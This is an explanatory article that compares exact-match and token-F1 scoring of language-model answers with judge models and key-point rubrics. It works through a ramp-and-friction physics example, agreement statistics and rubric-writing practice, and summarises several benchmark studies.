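# Grading model answers against rubrics and key points, compared with exact-match scoring

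## What a grader needs to know about an answer

In rubric grading, a grader checks a language model's answer against a list of what a good answer to that question should contain, and marks which items it has. The older and more common method is to compare the answer with a single stored correct answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published sets of test questions for language models) from conference papers up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact comparison with a stored answer for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used it for all of their scoring. A language model did some of the grading in 17.1%.

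A program can do exact-match scoring with only the stored answer and no knowledge of the subject. But a grader using a rubric or key points to decide whether an explanation contains a correct argument has to know the argument and recognise it in unfamiliar words.

A test item is one question together with whatever the evaluator has stored for grading answers to it. The response is what the model under test writes, and the reference answer is the stored answer, if there is one. A criterion is one statement about a response that a grader marks as met or not met, or rates on a short scale. A key point is a criterion that names one piece of content, and the rubric is the full list of criteria with their weights. The checker is the person, program, or judge model that decides on a criterion, where a judge model is a language model used as a grader. A verdict is the checker's decision on one criterion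 for one response.

### A worked item

A block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 5 m high and onto a floor with friction coefficient 0.25. How far does it slide along the floor?

At the bottom of the ramp, the block has kinetic energy mgh, where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the ramp. Friction removes μmg of that energy per metre of floor, where μ is the friction coefficient. Mass and gravity cancel, so the block stops after h/μ = 5/0.25 = 20 m. The reference answer is "20 m", and the rubric has four key points.

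| Key point | What the response should contain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | The speed at the bottom, v² = 2gh, or the kinetic energy there, mgh | 1 |
| K2 | The friction force, μmg, or the deceleration it causes, μg | 1 |
| K3 | A valid link between speed, friction and distance: the work-energy relation, or d = v²/2a | 1 |
| K4 | The answer, 20 m | 2 |

K1, K2 and K3 each allow for two routes, because a solver can work with energies or with speeds. In *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics problems, the grader splits the response's own derivation into steps instead of using a fixed list, because such problems often have several valid solutions. Each step gets 1, 0.5 or 0, and the final answer gets a separate, strict score.

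Now take three responses to the item.

- Response A sets mgh equal to μmgd, finds d = h/μ, and ends "twenty metres".
- Response B writes v² = gh, which is half the correct value, and takes the deceleration to be μg/2, which is also half the correct value. In d = v²/2a the two errors cancel, and the response ends "20 m".
- Response C has the same correct physics as A, slips when dividing 5 by 0.25, and ends "25 m".

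Suppose a program compares the closing phrase of each response with "20 m". Only B passes, and it gets full marks even though it is the one response with wrong physics. A fails because of how it writes the number and the unit. C fails because its number is wrong, which is fair if only the number is being graded. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) use the term "spurious reasoning" for a correct answer that a model reaches by flawed steps. They say the reason to grade intermediate steps at all is to detect such cases.

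### Four ways to grade

Exact match gives a response 1 if it is identical to a reference answer after some fixed clean-up, and 0 otherwise, so a correct explanation worded differently from the reference gets 0. The version most evaluators know comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring ignores punctuation and articles and accepts a match with any of several stored answers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends exact match where the answer has one canonical form, such as a label that can only be "positive" or "negative". He also distinguishes it from automatic checks that don't compare strings, such as running generated code against unit tests or accepting a number within a tolerance.

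Token F1 uses the same stored answer but gives partial credit for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it penalizes inessential differences in wording less than exact match does. In *SQuAD*, one person's answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when compared with other people's. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where another person had put "monsoon trough". But F1 doesn't account for which words matter most to the answer.

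Free-form judging needs no stored material. A judge model receives the question and the response, without criteria specific to the item, and returns an overall score or picks the better of two responses. Any information about what makes a good answer has to come from the model itself. For the block, it has to solve the problem, or at least detect that v² = gh is wrong. Raschka lists known weaknesses of judge models: they can favour longer responses, change their preference when the order of the candidates changes, and miss specialised factual errors. Giving the judge a checklist isn't enough to make this rubric grading. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, contrasts its own YES/NO verdict on every criterion with an earlier protocol in which the judge reads a checklist as guidance and then returns one number from 1 to 10. That number doesn't show which checklist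 items lowered the score.

Key-point coverage, an idea from the evaluation of retrieval systems, is the share of the key points that a response contains, usually weighted. The checker needs the list of key points and enough understanding to recognise each one in the response's own wording. In the prompt from *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), each point has a weight from 1 to 3 and gets 0 if the response omits it, 0.5 if the response partly covers it and 1 if the response fully covers it. *JFinBench* (2026), which draws on Japanese financial certification exams, uses coverage only for essays and takes the key points from the exam's answer key. For multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the chosen option, and for short answers, a judge model decides whether the response is equivalent to the reference.

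Teachers call a rubric holistic if it gives one overall mark and analytic if it gives separate marks for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) argue for analytic rubrics in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading. If each criterion goes to the judge model in a separate call, a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the verdict on the next. An evaluator can also measure agreement on each criterion to find the unreliable ones, and a developer can see what the model failed at. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write the criteria and that each one adds another chance of a wrong verdict.

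### Two senses of "machine-checkable"

Rubric designers often ask for criteria that a machine can check, in either a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, a program can decide from the response whether the criterion is met, without a model. K4 nearly meets this standard, because a program can extract the final quantity, convert it to metres and test whether it equals 20. In the loose sense, a judge model can decide without an expert present. K3 is checkable only in the loose sense, because there are too many valid ways to link speed, friction and distance for pattern matching to detect.

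Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, tried to move criteria from the loose sense to the strict one. They point out that a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" is easy to read but still needs a person or a judge model to interpret it. They had language models translate worded criteria into Python functions, once for each benchmark, and measured how often the resulting score ranked the better of two responses higher. On a set of arguments rated for quality, the best program did so 91% of the time, against 76% for a judge model applying the worded criteria. On a set of medical questions, the figures were 53% and 52%, both close to chance. The judge was a fairly small model (Qwen3-30B), which may explain part of the contrast. A fixed procedure can also contain errors. One of the generated functions set its maximum at 20 points, although its positive parts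 added up to 19.

How much a program can check depends on the field. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an attempt to build programmatic checks for law and journalism. The checks applied to fewer than a quarter of the items. Most press releases, for instance, contain no figure that a company filing could confirm. The results of the checks also predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

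A program can be a much better grader than a judge model when it has direct access to the evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents that operate desktop software. People graded 120 completed tasks, and then a hard-coded verifier and a judge model graded them using the same checklist. The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The verifier could inspect the application's state directly, while the judge worked from screenshots. On single checklist items, the verifier agreed with the human graders 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, so a gap of five points per item grew to fifteen points per task.

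### Measuring agreement

Comparisons like these call for a measure of agreement, and the raw percentage is a poor one because graders agree partly by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a physicist and a judge model each give a verdict on K3 for 100 responses. Both mark it as met in 45 and as not met in 35, so observed agreement is 80%. Only the judge marks it as met in another 15, and only the physicist does in the remaining 5. The judge therefore marks 60 responses as met and the physicist 50. Two graders assigning verdicts at random at those rates would agree on "met" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and on "not met" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

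Kappa is known to have a quirk: it can fall when graders give nearly all responses the same mark, even if they agree just as often. Suppose K3 is so easy that each grader marks it as met in 90 of the 100 responses, and they never fail the same response. They still agree on 80 responses, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa drops to −0.11.

A low kappa can mean that the graders are poor or only that the data are lopsided, and readers need the raw agreement and the spread of the verdicts to tell which. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models grade reports by three "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write up what they find, on a benchmark with 931 criteria. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, reports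 that ratings of one quality of the summaries agreed exactly in 78.6% of cases, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell into a single category.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two grading methods agree on the order of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both methods order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If exact match ranks four models P, Q, R, S and a rubric ranks them P, R, Q, S, the methods agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

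Two judges can agree more closely on the ranking of systems, which tau measures, than on individual verdicts, which kappa measures. The two judge models that Rao and Callison-Burch used disagreed on more than a fifth of the verdicts, but both ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, giving a tau of 1. Disagreements over single verdicts can cancel out in an average over many questions. The benchmark's creators, using an older judge model, had found OpenAI's system ahead of Google's by 0.703 to 0.693. Swapping those two systems lowers tau to 0.33, even though their scores differed by only 0.01, so tau deserves little weight when there are only three systems.

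### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that two graders, or one grader on two occasions, reach the same verdicts on the same responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies the terms of school testing to this setting, treating the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the judge model as the scorer. One statistic from school testing, KR-20, measures how consistent a test's yes/no questions are with one another. When it is computed on a judge's verdicts, it depends mostly on the responses and doesn't measure the judge's reliability, though a reader might assume it does. In one case it was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value.

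A score is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures. Graders can be reliable without being valid, since two graders with the same blind spot will agree. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They made small edits to the claims, some changing only the style and others changing how much was claimed, for example by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators confirmed the direction of these changes in strength. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, their verdicts stayed the same, as they should, under 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits to how much was claimed. This is one narrow kind of judgement, and a judge model that overlooks a stronger adverb might still catch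 a missing factor of two. But the usual checks on judge models test only whether verdicts stay the same under irrelevant edits, and Chen and colleagues prove that a good result on such checks puts no bound on how often a judge misses changes that matter.

Exact match is as reliable as a grader can be, because it gives the same response the same verdict on every run. Its validity depends on what the score is used to claim. Response B's pass is good evidence that the model can produce "20 m" but bad evidence that it understands friction. Bean and colleagues similarly find that GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems scored by exact match, is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. They ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

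## Exact match and token F1

Response A failed the ramp question because it ended with "twenty metres" and the reference answer was "20 m". An exact-match scorer extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (removes differences that shouldn't count, such as capital letters), compares it with each reference answer, and keeps the best result.

### Exact match step by step

Models rarely write the answer alone, so evaluators usually tell them to end with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer: 20 m". A regular expression (a text-search pattern) then extracts the text after the phrase. If a model leaves the phrase out, the scorer has nothing to compare, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat the response. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, tries six patterns on each multiple-choice response and uses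 a judge model when none of them finds an answer. If the judge can't find one either, the response is excluded from the calculation rather than counted as wrong.

The best-known normalisation rules are those of SQuAD. Its official scoring script (there is a copy on Hugging Face) converts both strings to lower case, deletes punctuation and articles, and collapses extra spaces. If the reference answer is "20 m", then "20 M." passes, but "20m" fails because the script doesn't add the missing space. "2.0 m" also passes, because deleting the decimal point turns it into "20 m". Deleting punctuation makes sense for SQuAD, whose answers are phrases copied from Wikipedia articles, but not for quantities in physics. Raschka advises evaluators to choose rules that suit the task and to fix them in advance, rather than adjust them after seeing a model's mistakes.

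Exact match accepts any stored reference answer, so Response A would be marked correct if "twenty metres" were added to the list. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that exact match is limited by how complete this list is, and it is hard to think of every acceptable wording in advance. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many models kept giving the same unlisted answer to certain questions, and it turned out to be a valid synonym.

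### Token F1

Token F1 splits the same normalised strings into tokens, which here are the words between spaces, and counts the tokens that the response and the reference share.

- Precision, P, is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in the response.
- Recall, R, is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in the reference.
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if there are no shared tokens.

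F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. With several reference answers, the script again keeps the best score. Here are six possible answers to the ramp question, scored against "20 m" with SQuAD's rules.

| Extracted answer | Correct? | Exact match | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| twenty metres | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The block slides 20 m along the floor | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
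| 25 m | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not 20 m | No | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 m | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not 20 m" has three tokens and shares two of them with the reference, so P = 2/3, R = 2/2 and F1 = (2 × 2/3 × 1)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.8. It denies the correct answer but scores higher than a full sentence that states it, because F1 counts one surplus word in "Not 20 m" and four in the full sentence.

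*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of this from real systems' answers to SQuAD questions. On a question about two classes of computational problem, the answer "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. On a question about which types of teachers are retiring most, "secondary school" gets 0.8 against "secondary school teachers", although anyone who had read the question would accept it. A sea-level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" gets 0 against "50–140 cm".

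To get a verdict of right or wrong from F1, an evaluator also has to choose a threshold. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compared F1 at three thresholds with human grades for 1,688 answers to a reading test. F1 disagreed with the human verdicts 303 times at a threshold of 0.3, 51 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.7. The error rate therefore ranged from 3% to 18% depending on the threshold, which evaluators normally choose without hand-graded answers to guide them.

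No F1 threshold works for every question. In an example from the same group's follow-up paper, *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), "Joseph Biden" scores 0.5 against "Joe Biden" and is correct. "2021" also scores 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021", but it is too vague to answer the question of when Biden became president.

### How often string comparison rejects a correct answer

When people took the test for *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, the scorer marked them down for typing "0" when the reference answer was "zero".

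Bulian and colleagues measured how common such cases were. They took systems' SQuAD answers that exact match had rejected and asked human raters whether each one was at least as good as the reference answer. The raters accepted 55% of these answers, and two raters judging the same answer agreed 92% of the time.

They also compared three systems' exact-match scores with their accuracy according to the raters. BiDAF, the weakest, scored 71.6% under exact match and 83.3% according to the raters. XLNet scored 88.6% and 96.7%, and Luke 89.8% and 96.8%. The order of the systems stayed the same, but Luke's lead over XLNet shrank from more than a point to 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error. F1 scores were closer to the raters' figures, but they depended on how many references the dataset had. With one reference per question instead of about three, each system's F1 fell by roughly 7.5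 points.

In their error analysis for PEDANTS, Li and colleagues sampled 63 cases in which exact match and human graders disagreed. In 56 of them, exact match rejected an answer that people accepted. The sample contains only disagreements, so it shows which kind of error was more common but not how often exact match errs. Many of the rejected answers were rewordings, such as "as being satirical" for "by labeling it satire". Others gave more detail than the reference, such as "Bergen county, New Jersey" for "Bergen".

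The systems in Bulian's study copied short phrases from a passage, but current models write their own sentences, which gives extraction and comparison more chances to fail. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks, asked them to end with "Final answer:", and measured how many points each model lost at each step. The study took another model's verdicts as the standard of correctness, and these agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

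On maths problems, Llama-3 70B didn't follow the requested format more than 60% of the time. It lost 30.4 points of accuracy, 29.0 of them because the answer-extraction pattern found no answer. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 28.7 points, all at the comparison step, often because it put too many words after "Final answer:". That step used ROUGE-L, a measure based on shared word sequences that is more lenient than exact match.

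The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen-3 32B dropping about 18 places out of 36 on multiple-choice tasks. String comparison can still rank systems correctly if it penalises them all about equally, as it roughly did for Bulian's three systems, but not if some models follow the format and others don't. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, so the problem may be smaller for the strongest current models, which are not among the 36. But Llama-3 70B was one of the two largest models in the study.

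### Looser comparisons with the same stored answer

An evaluator can keep the reference answer but replace the string comparison with a more lenient check. For numbers, this is usually a tolerance. On the ramp question, a 1% tolerance would accept any answer from 19.8 to 20.2 metres. A program that also converts units would pass "2,000 cm" and fail "2.0 m", which SQuAD's script gets wrong.

For a formula, a program can test whether two expressions are algebraically equal. In *PoTRE* (2026), strict matching rejected correct answers such as 7/5 where the reference was 1.4, and a sum of two fractions where the reference had them combined into one. Math-Verify, an open-source checker, handles such cases by extracting the answer, converting it into an expression in the algebra library SymPy, and comparing that with the reference, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. *Fixing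 Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face used it to re-score all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard, because the old scorer had been misgrading maths answers.

Symbolic checkers are still too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports tests of three checkers, including Math-Verify, on four sets of maths problems. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers. Trivial differences in notation can cause a rejection. In one case listed in *TinyV* (2025), the upper end of an interval was written as +∞ in the reference answer and ∞ in the model's answer.

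If the answer is code, a program can run it and check the result. *Less Is More* (2026) tested models on writing database-style queries for analysing software. One model's queries were identical to the stored query 26.7% of the time, but returned the same result 43.3% of the time.

Current benchmarks combine several of these checks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes the tests behind its overall index of model ability in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One of them is CritPt v2, a science benchmark that uses a dedicated grading server to check answers in the form of numbers, symbolic expressions or Python functions.

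Another solution is to give the model a closed list of options and compare only the letter it picks. Artificial Analysis scored two older benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, this way, and the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark does the same for some of its questions. Wording no longer matters, but the task becomes easier, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they removed the options from GPQA Diamond and had models write their own answers, accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

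The loosest comparison uses a judge model only to decide whether the response gives the same answer as the reference, given the question and both answers. Unlike a judge in free-form judging, it doesn't have to solve the problem. *VerifyBench* (2025) prompts the judge to compare only final results, to ignore errors in the working, and not to check the answer for itself. With that prompt, Response A to the ramp question should pass and Response C should fail. Response B should also pass, because this method, like exact match, gives full marks to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

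Artificial Analysis uses an equivalence judge for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark grades its short-answer questions by a majority vote of three judges, each from a different company.

Chandak and colleagues found that a judge model grades much more accurately when it has the reference answer. On a set of competition maths problems, they measured agreement with a symbolic checker using Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. Scores from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26. Checking responses against the reference usually cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they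 have options to consider.

The method requires questions with only one correct answer. To meet this requirement, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their original multiple-choice questions, many of which made sense only with the answer options. The method also adds the judge's own errors, including those that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) attributes to the judge's prior knowledge.

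It is also not always obvious how lenient the judge should be. *PoTRE* counts "Aspergillosis" as correct where the reference was "Fungal infection", because it is more specific. But aspergillosis is only one of many fungal infections, and nothing in the reference confirms that this patient had it.

### AusClinBench

Structured fields also reduce the effect of wording on the score. The evaluator asks the model to fill in a form with named fields, and a program compares the fields one by one, ignoring their order and spacing. Epstein (2026) used such a form with exact match in *AusClinBench* and documented the problems in unusual detail.

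Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises, what a doctor may bill and who should get which vaccine. He tested 28 models between July and October 2026. A response is correct only if every field matches the key exactly, so no judge model is needed. The form has a separate field for declining to answer. One question asks whether a practice may quote genuine patient reviews on its website and what the maximum fine is for an individual. The key is "false" and 60000, and 12 of the 28 models matched both.

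Each model answered every question twice, once without help and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein called it a recall failure when a model was wrong without the rule and right with it. When a model was wrong both times, he called it a reasoning failure, since the model had the rule and apparently couldn't apply it. All 28 models answered the website question correctly when given the rule.

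By early September, Epstein had run 25 models and recorded 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 model-question pairs. He then read the items behind most of these failures. In many cases the model had given the right answer in other words, such as "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb", or "only if clinically necessary" where the key was "clinically necessary". One answer, "2-6", failed because the model had used a different kind of dash.

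Eleven questions had free-text keys of this kind. Epstein had already fixed two of them, and on 7 September he gave the other nine a closed list of options and re-ran every model on them. Reasoning failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16, which lowered the total from 168 to 77. The other 61 failures didn't change because he didn't re-run those questions.

The option lists removed differences in wording, but they also made the questions easier, since a model could now recognise an answer it wouldn't have produced. Epstein concludes that his data can't separate the two effects, so wording may not have caused all 91 of the failures that disappeared. On one of the nine questions, accuracy without the rule rose from 0% to 96%, which fits either explanation. Epstein also ran the original answers through a mechanical normaliser that ignored case, underscores, types of dash and leading articles.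 It recovered only 25 of the 107. Most of the rest differed from the key by paraphrase, which he says only a human can judge. A person could separate the two effects by grading the original free-text answers for equivalence, though that would bring back the human judgement that exact match is meant to avoid.

Models still got some questions wrong when given options. Epstein took many of the wrong options from answers that models had given. On a question about a rule that allows for "exceptional circumstances", 13 of the 28 models still chose "no exception applies", though they had been given the rule. That looks like a real error of reading or reasoning, and it is easier to see now that the wording errors are gone. In the current release, 81 of 3,398 pairs are reasoning failures, which Epstein treats as an upper bound because 24 questions still have a free-text field.

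Another error was in the answer key. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever that left no heart disease. Epstein had taken the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review. In 2020, the Australian guideline changed the minimum to five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. The scorer marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the outdated one.

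AusClinBench automatically revisits each source to confirm that the quoted sentence is still there. This check missed the error, presumably because the 2017 article has not changed. Epstein found the mistake while analysing the results for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. He warns against using agreement among models to find wrong answer keys, because eight of nine models gave the same wrong answer to a billing question.

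The correction moved each model's score by only 0.7 points, but Epstein also wanted to know whether the best model met a 95% standard. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with a margin of error from 87.1% to 96.0%, so it may or may not have met the standard. Two more wrong answer keys among the questions it got right would have put it clearly below 95%. Epstein wrote all the keys himself, and no independent clinician has reviewed them yet.

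### What exact match does well

Exact match is fast and costs almost nothing. Li and colleagues used it to score 10,000 answers in about three seconds on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 at 2024 prices. A developer who scores a model repeatedly during training will notice the difference, even if judge models have become much cheaper since.

Exact match also gives the same result every time. *LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the documentation for the medical benchmark MedVision, warns that a judge model's output can change between runs on identical hardware, even when the model always picks the most probable next word. It recommends publishing the judge's saved verdicts rather than expecting a second run to reproduce them.

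Anyone who has the key and the responses can check the score. When Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever key, he re-scored the stored answers without calling any model again, and could say exactly which verdicts had changed. If a judge model had graded the answers, he would also have had to measure how often the judge was wrong. But outsiders can't check all of AusClinBench, because Epstein has released only 30 of the 142 questions to keep the rest out of future training data.

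## Writing key points that can be checked

A rubric is a list of statements, each of which can be wrong in a different way, while an exact-match key is one short string. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 physician-written criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. The median answer had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria named content to avoid.

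### From a model solution to criteria

To write the rubric for the ramp question, an expert first writes a full solution, then lists what every correct solution needs: the speed or energy at the bottom, the effect of friction, a link between the two, and the distance. The expert's solution also includes the fact that the mass cancels, but this doesn't belong on the list because a solver who starts from v² = 2gh and a deceleration of μg never has to mention mass.

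Next, the expert splits statements joined by "and". If a criterion read "finds the speed and the friction force", a checker would have no correct verdict for a response that found only one of them. Rubric designers call a criterion atomic if it covers a single thing. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, makes an exception for a claim joined to its reason, because the two form one insight. Statements joined by "or", like the speed or the energy in K1, should usually stay whole, because either alternative is enough.

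Numbers need a tolerance. A solver who rounds the speed to 9.9 m/s and the deceleration to 2.5 m/s² gets 19.6 m, so a 1% tolerance would fail a sound solution. A 3% tolerance would pass it and still reject Response C's 25 m.

The weights should match what the evaluator wants to measure. When K4, the final number, counts double, Response B gets 3 points out of 5 for meeting K3 and K4, despite its wrong physics. Response C, whose only error is in the division, also gets 3, for meeting K1, K2 and K3. An evaluator who cares more about reasoning can cut K4's weight to 1, which gives B 2 out of 4 and C 3 out of 4.

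*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instructs the experts who write its rubrics to test them for completeness. Any response that satisfies every positive criterion and triggers no negative one must be a high-quality answer. The ramp rubric fails this test because a response could meet all four key points and then falsely add that a heavier block would stop sooner. Key points only detect what should be there, so catching a false addition requires a pitfall criterion, which names an error and deducts points if the response makes it. The same instructions forbid penalising one error twice. A pitfall criterion for v² = gh would break that rule, since Response B has already lost K1 for that error.

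Finally, the expert tries the list on some responses. Maloo uses imagined ones. A competent response should pass all five core criteria, a superficial one should fail one or two, and one that only restates the task should fail at least three. This takes little effort, but imagined responses cover only the routes the expert has thought of. Response A sets mgh equal to μmgd in a single line and never mentions the bottom of the ramp, so a checker that read K1 literally would fail it. After seeing A, the expert would add "or sets mgh equal to the work done against friction" to K1 as another alternative.

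### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the evaluator also wants to grade the explanation, and the draft rubric has the criterion "explains the physics well". Two careful physicists could disagree about whether a response meets it, and a judge model might reward good prose instead. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that requires an answer to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge given only this rubric may rate a well-written reply highly even if it promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the policy allows 30.

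For the ramp question, the expert could replace the vague criterion with these:

| Criterion | Met if the response says that | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Why the energy at the bottom is mgh | The ramp has no friction, so the block loses no energy on the way down | v² = 2gh with no reason |
| Why the friction force is μmg | The floor is level, so it pushes up with a force equal to the block's weight | μmg with no reason |
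| Why the block stops where it does | Friction has removed all the kinetic energy, or has slowed the block steadily to zero | d = v²/2a with no reason |
| Pitfall: a false claim about mass | A heavier or lighter block would slide a different distance | Leaving mass out |

These criteria are fair only if the question includes an instruction to explain each step. The original question is only how far the block slides, and a response can answer it correctly without saying why the floor pushes up.

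The last column matters because a judge model needs a clear boundary between verdicts. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) had GPT-5.1 and experienced instructors rate questions for a statistics course. For "openness", or how much freedom a question leaves the student, the model and the human raters chose the same level 55.7% of the time. The model rated questions as less open if they had a standard answer, even when students had to write that answer in their own words. Rewriting the rubric to specify what counts as evidence for each level and how to decide between neighbouring levels raised agreement to 83.3% for openness, and from 70.5% to 95.0% for cognitive depth. Making the model reason before scoring with the old rubric raised agreement on openness only to 63.0%.

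Some of that gain may have come from the second set of questions being easier to rate, since each version of the rubric also guided the model that generated the questions. But agreement between the two human raters also improved slightly, from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.78.

### Criteria for one question or for many

A general criterion such as "explains the physics well" can be reused for every physics question. Writing criteria for each question is slow, and doing so for HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead uses a reusable list, which two experts validated in several weeks. One item requires the correct diagnosis according to the latest guidelines, so the judge model has to determine the diagnosis itself. Another calls for a combination therapy, which is right for only some patients.

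*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka et al., 2025) compared question-specific and generic rubrics for grading students' Java code. The data were 150 submissions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website and 80 answers to a university exam in object-oriented programming. Two final-year students marked all of them with the question-specific rubrics. One problem was to test whether two words are anagrams, and its rubric had a separate marking scheme for each of three solutions: keeping one tally of letters, keeping two tallies and comparing them, or sorting both words. A group of language models then graded the same code, once with the specific rubric and once with a generic scale from 0 to 4.

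On the algorithm problems, the models' marks correlated with the human marks at 0.56 under the generic scale and 0.83 under the specific rubrics. Kappa, with the marks grouped into five bands, rose from 0.16 to 0.65. On the exam, the rubric made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.90 in both conditions, and kappa was 0.51 in one condition and 0.55 in the other. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the exam's design. Students filled in a template by following detailed instructions, so most of their code resembled the model solution, which the graders had in both conditions. Algorithm problems have several good solutions, so a single model solution is little help in grading the others.

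The comparison favours the specific rubrics, because the human markers used them too. It shows that language models can apply a marking scheme much as people do, but not that the scheme gives the right marks. The two students marked together, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed. The study also covers only one programming language and a few models.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, avoided the circularity by starting from answers of known quality. They took 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a fabrication, and counted how often a rubric scored the correct answer higher, with a tie counting as half. More specific rubrics separated the pairs better and narrowed the gap between weak and strong judge models, which could rely less on their own knowledge.

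Most of this benefit came from criteria that state a fact to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria from the most specific rubrics, the score on the hardest pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. The model that wrote these rubrics had access to the dataset's background information, so an author without it might not do as well.

### How rubrics go wrong

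*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric faults in a taxonomy called RIFT, built from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Most of the examples below come from that paper. The last is a made-up rubric for the ramp question.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | All 10 points are for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
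| Bundled requirements | One 10-point item covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and interest |
| Claims the checker can't verify | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals |
| Missing requirement | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling |
| Redundancy | Clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding each get 5 points |
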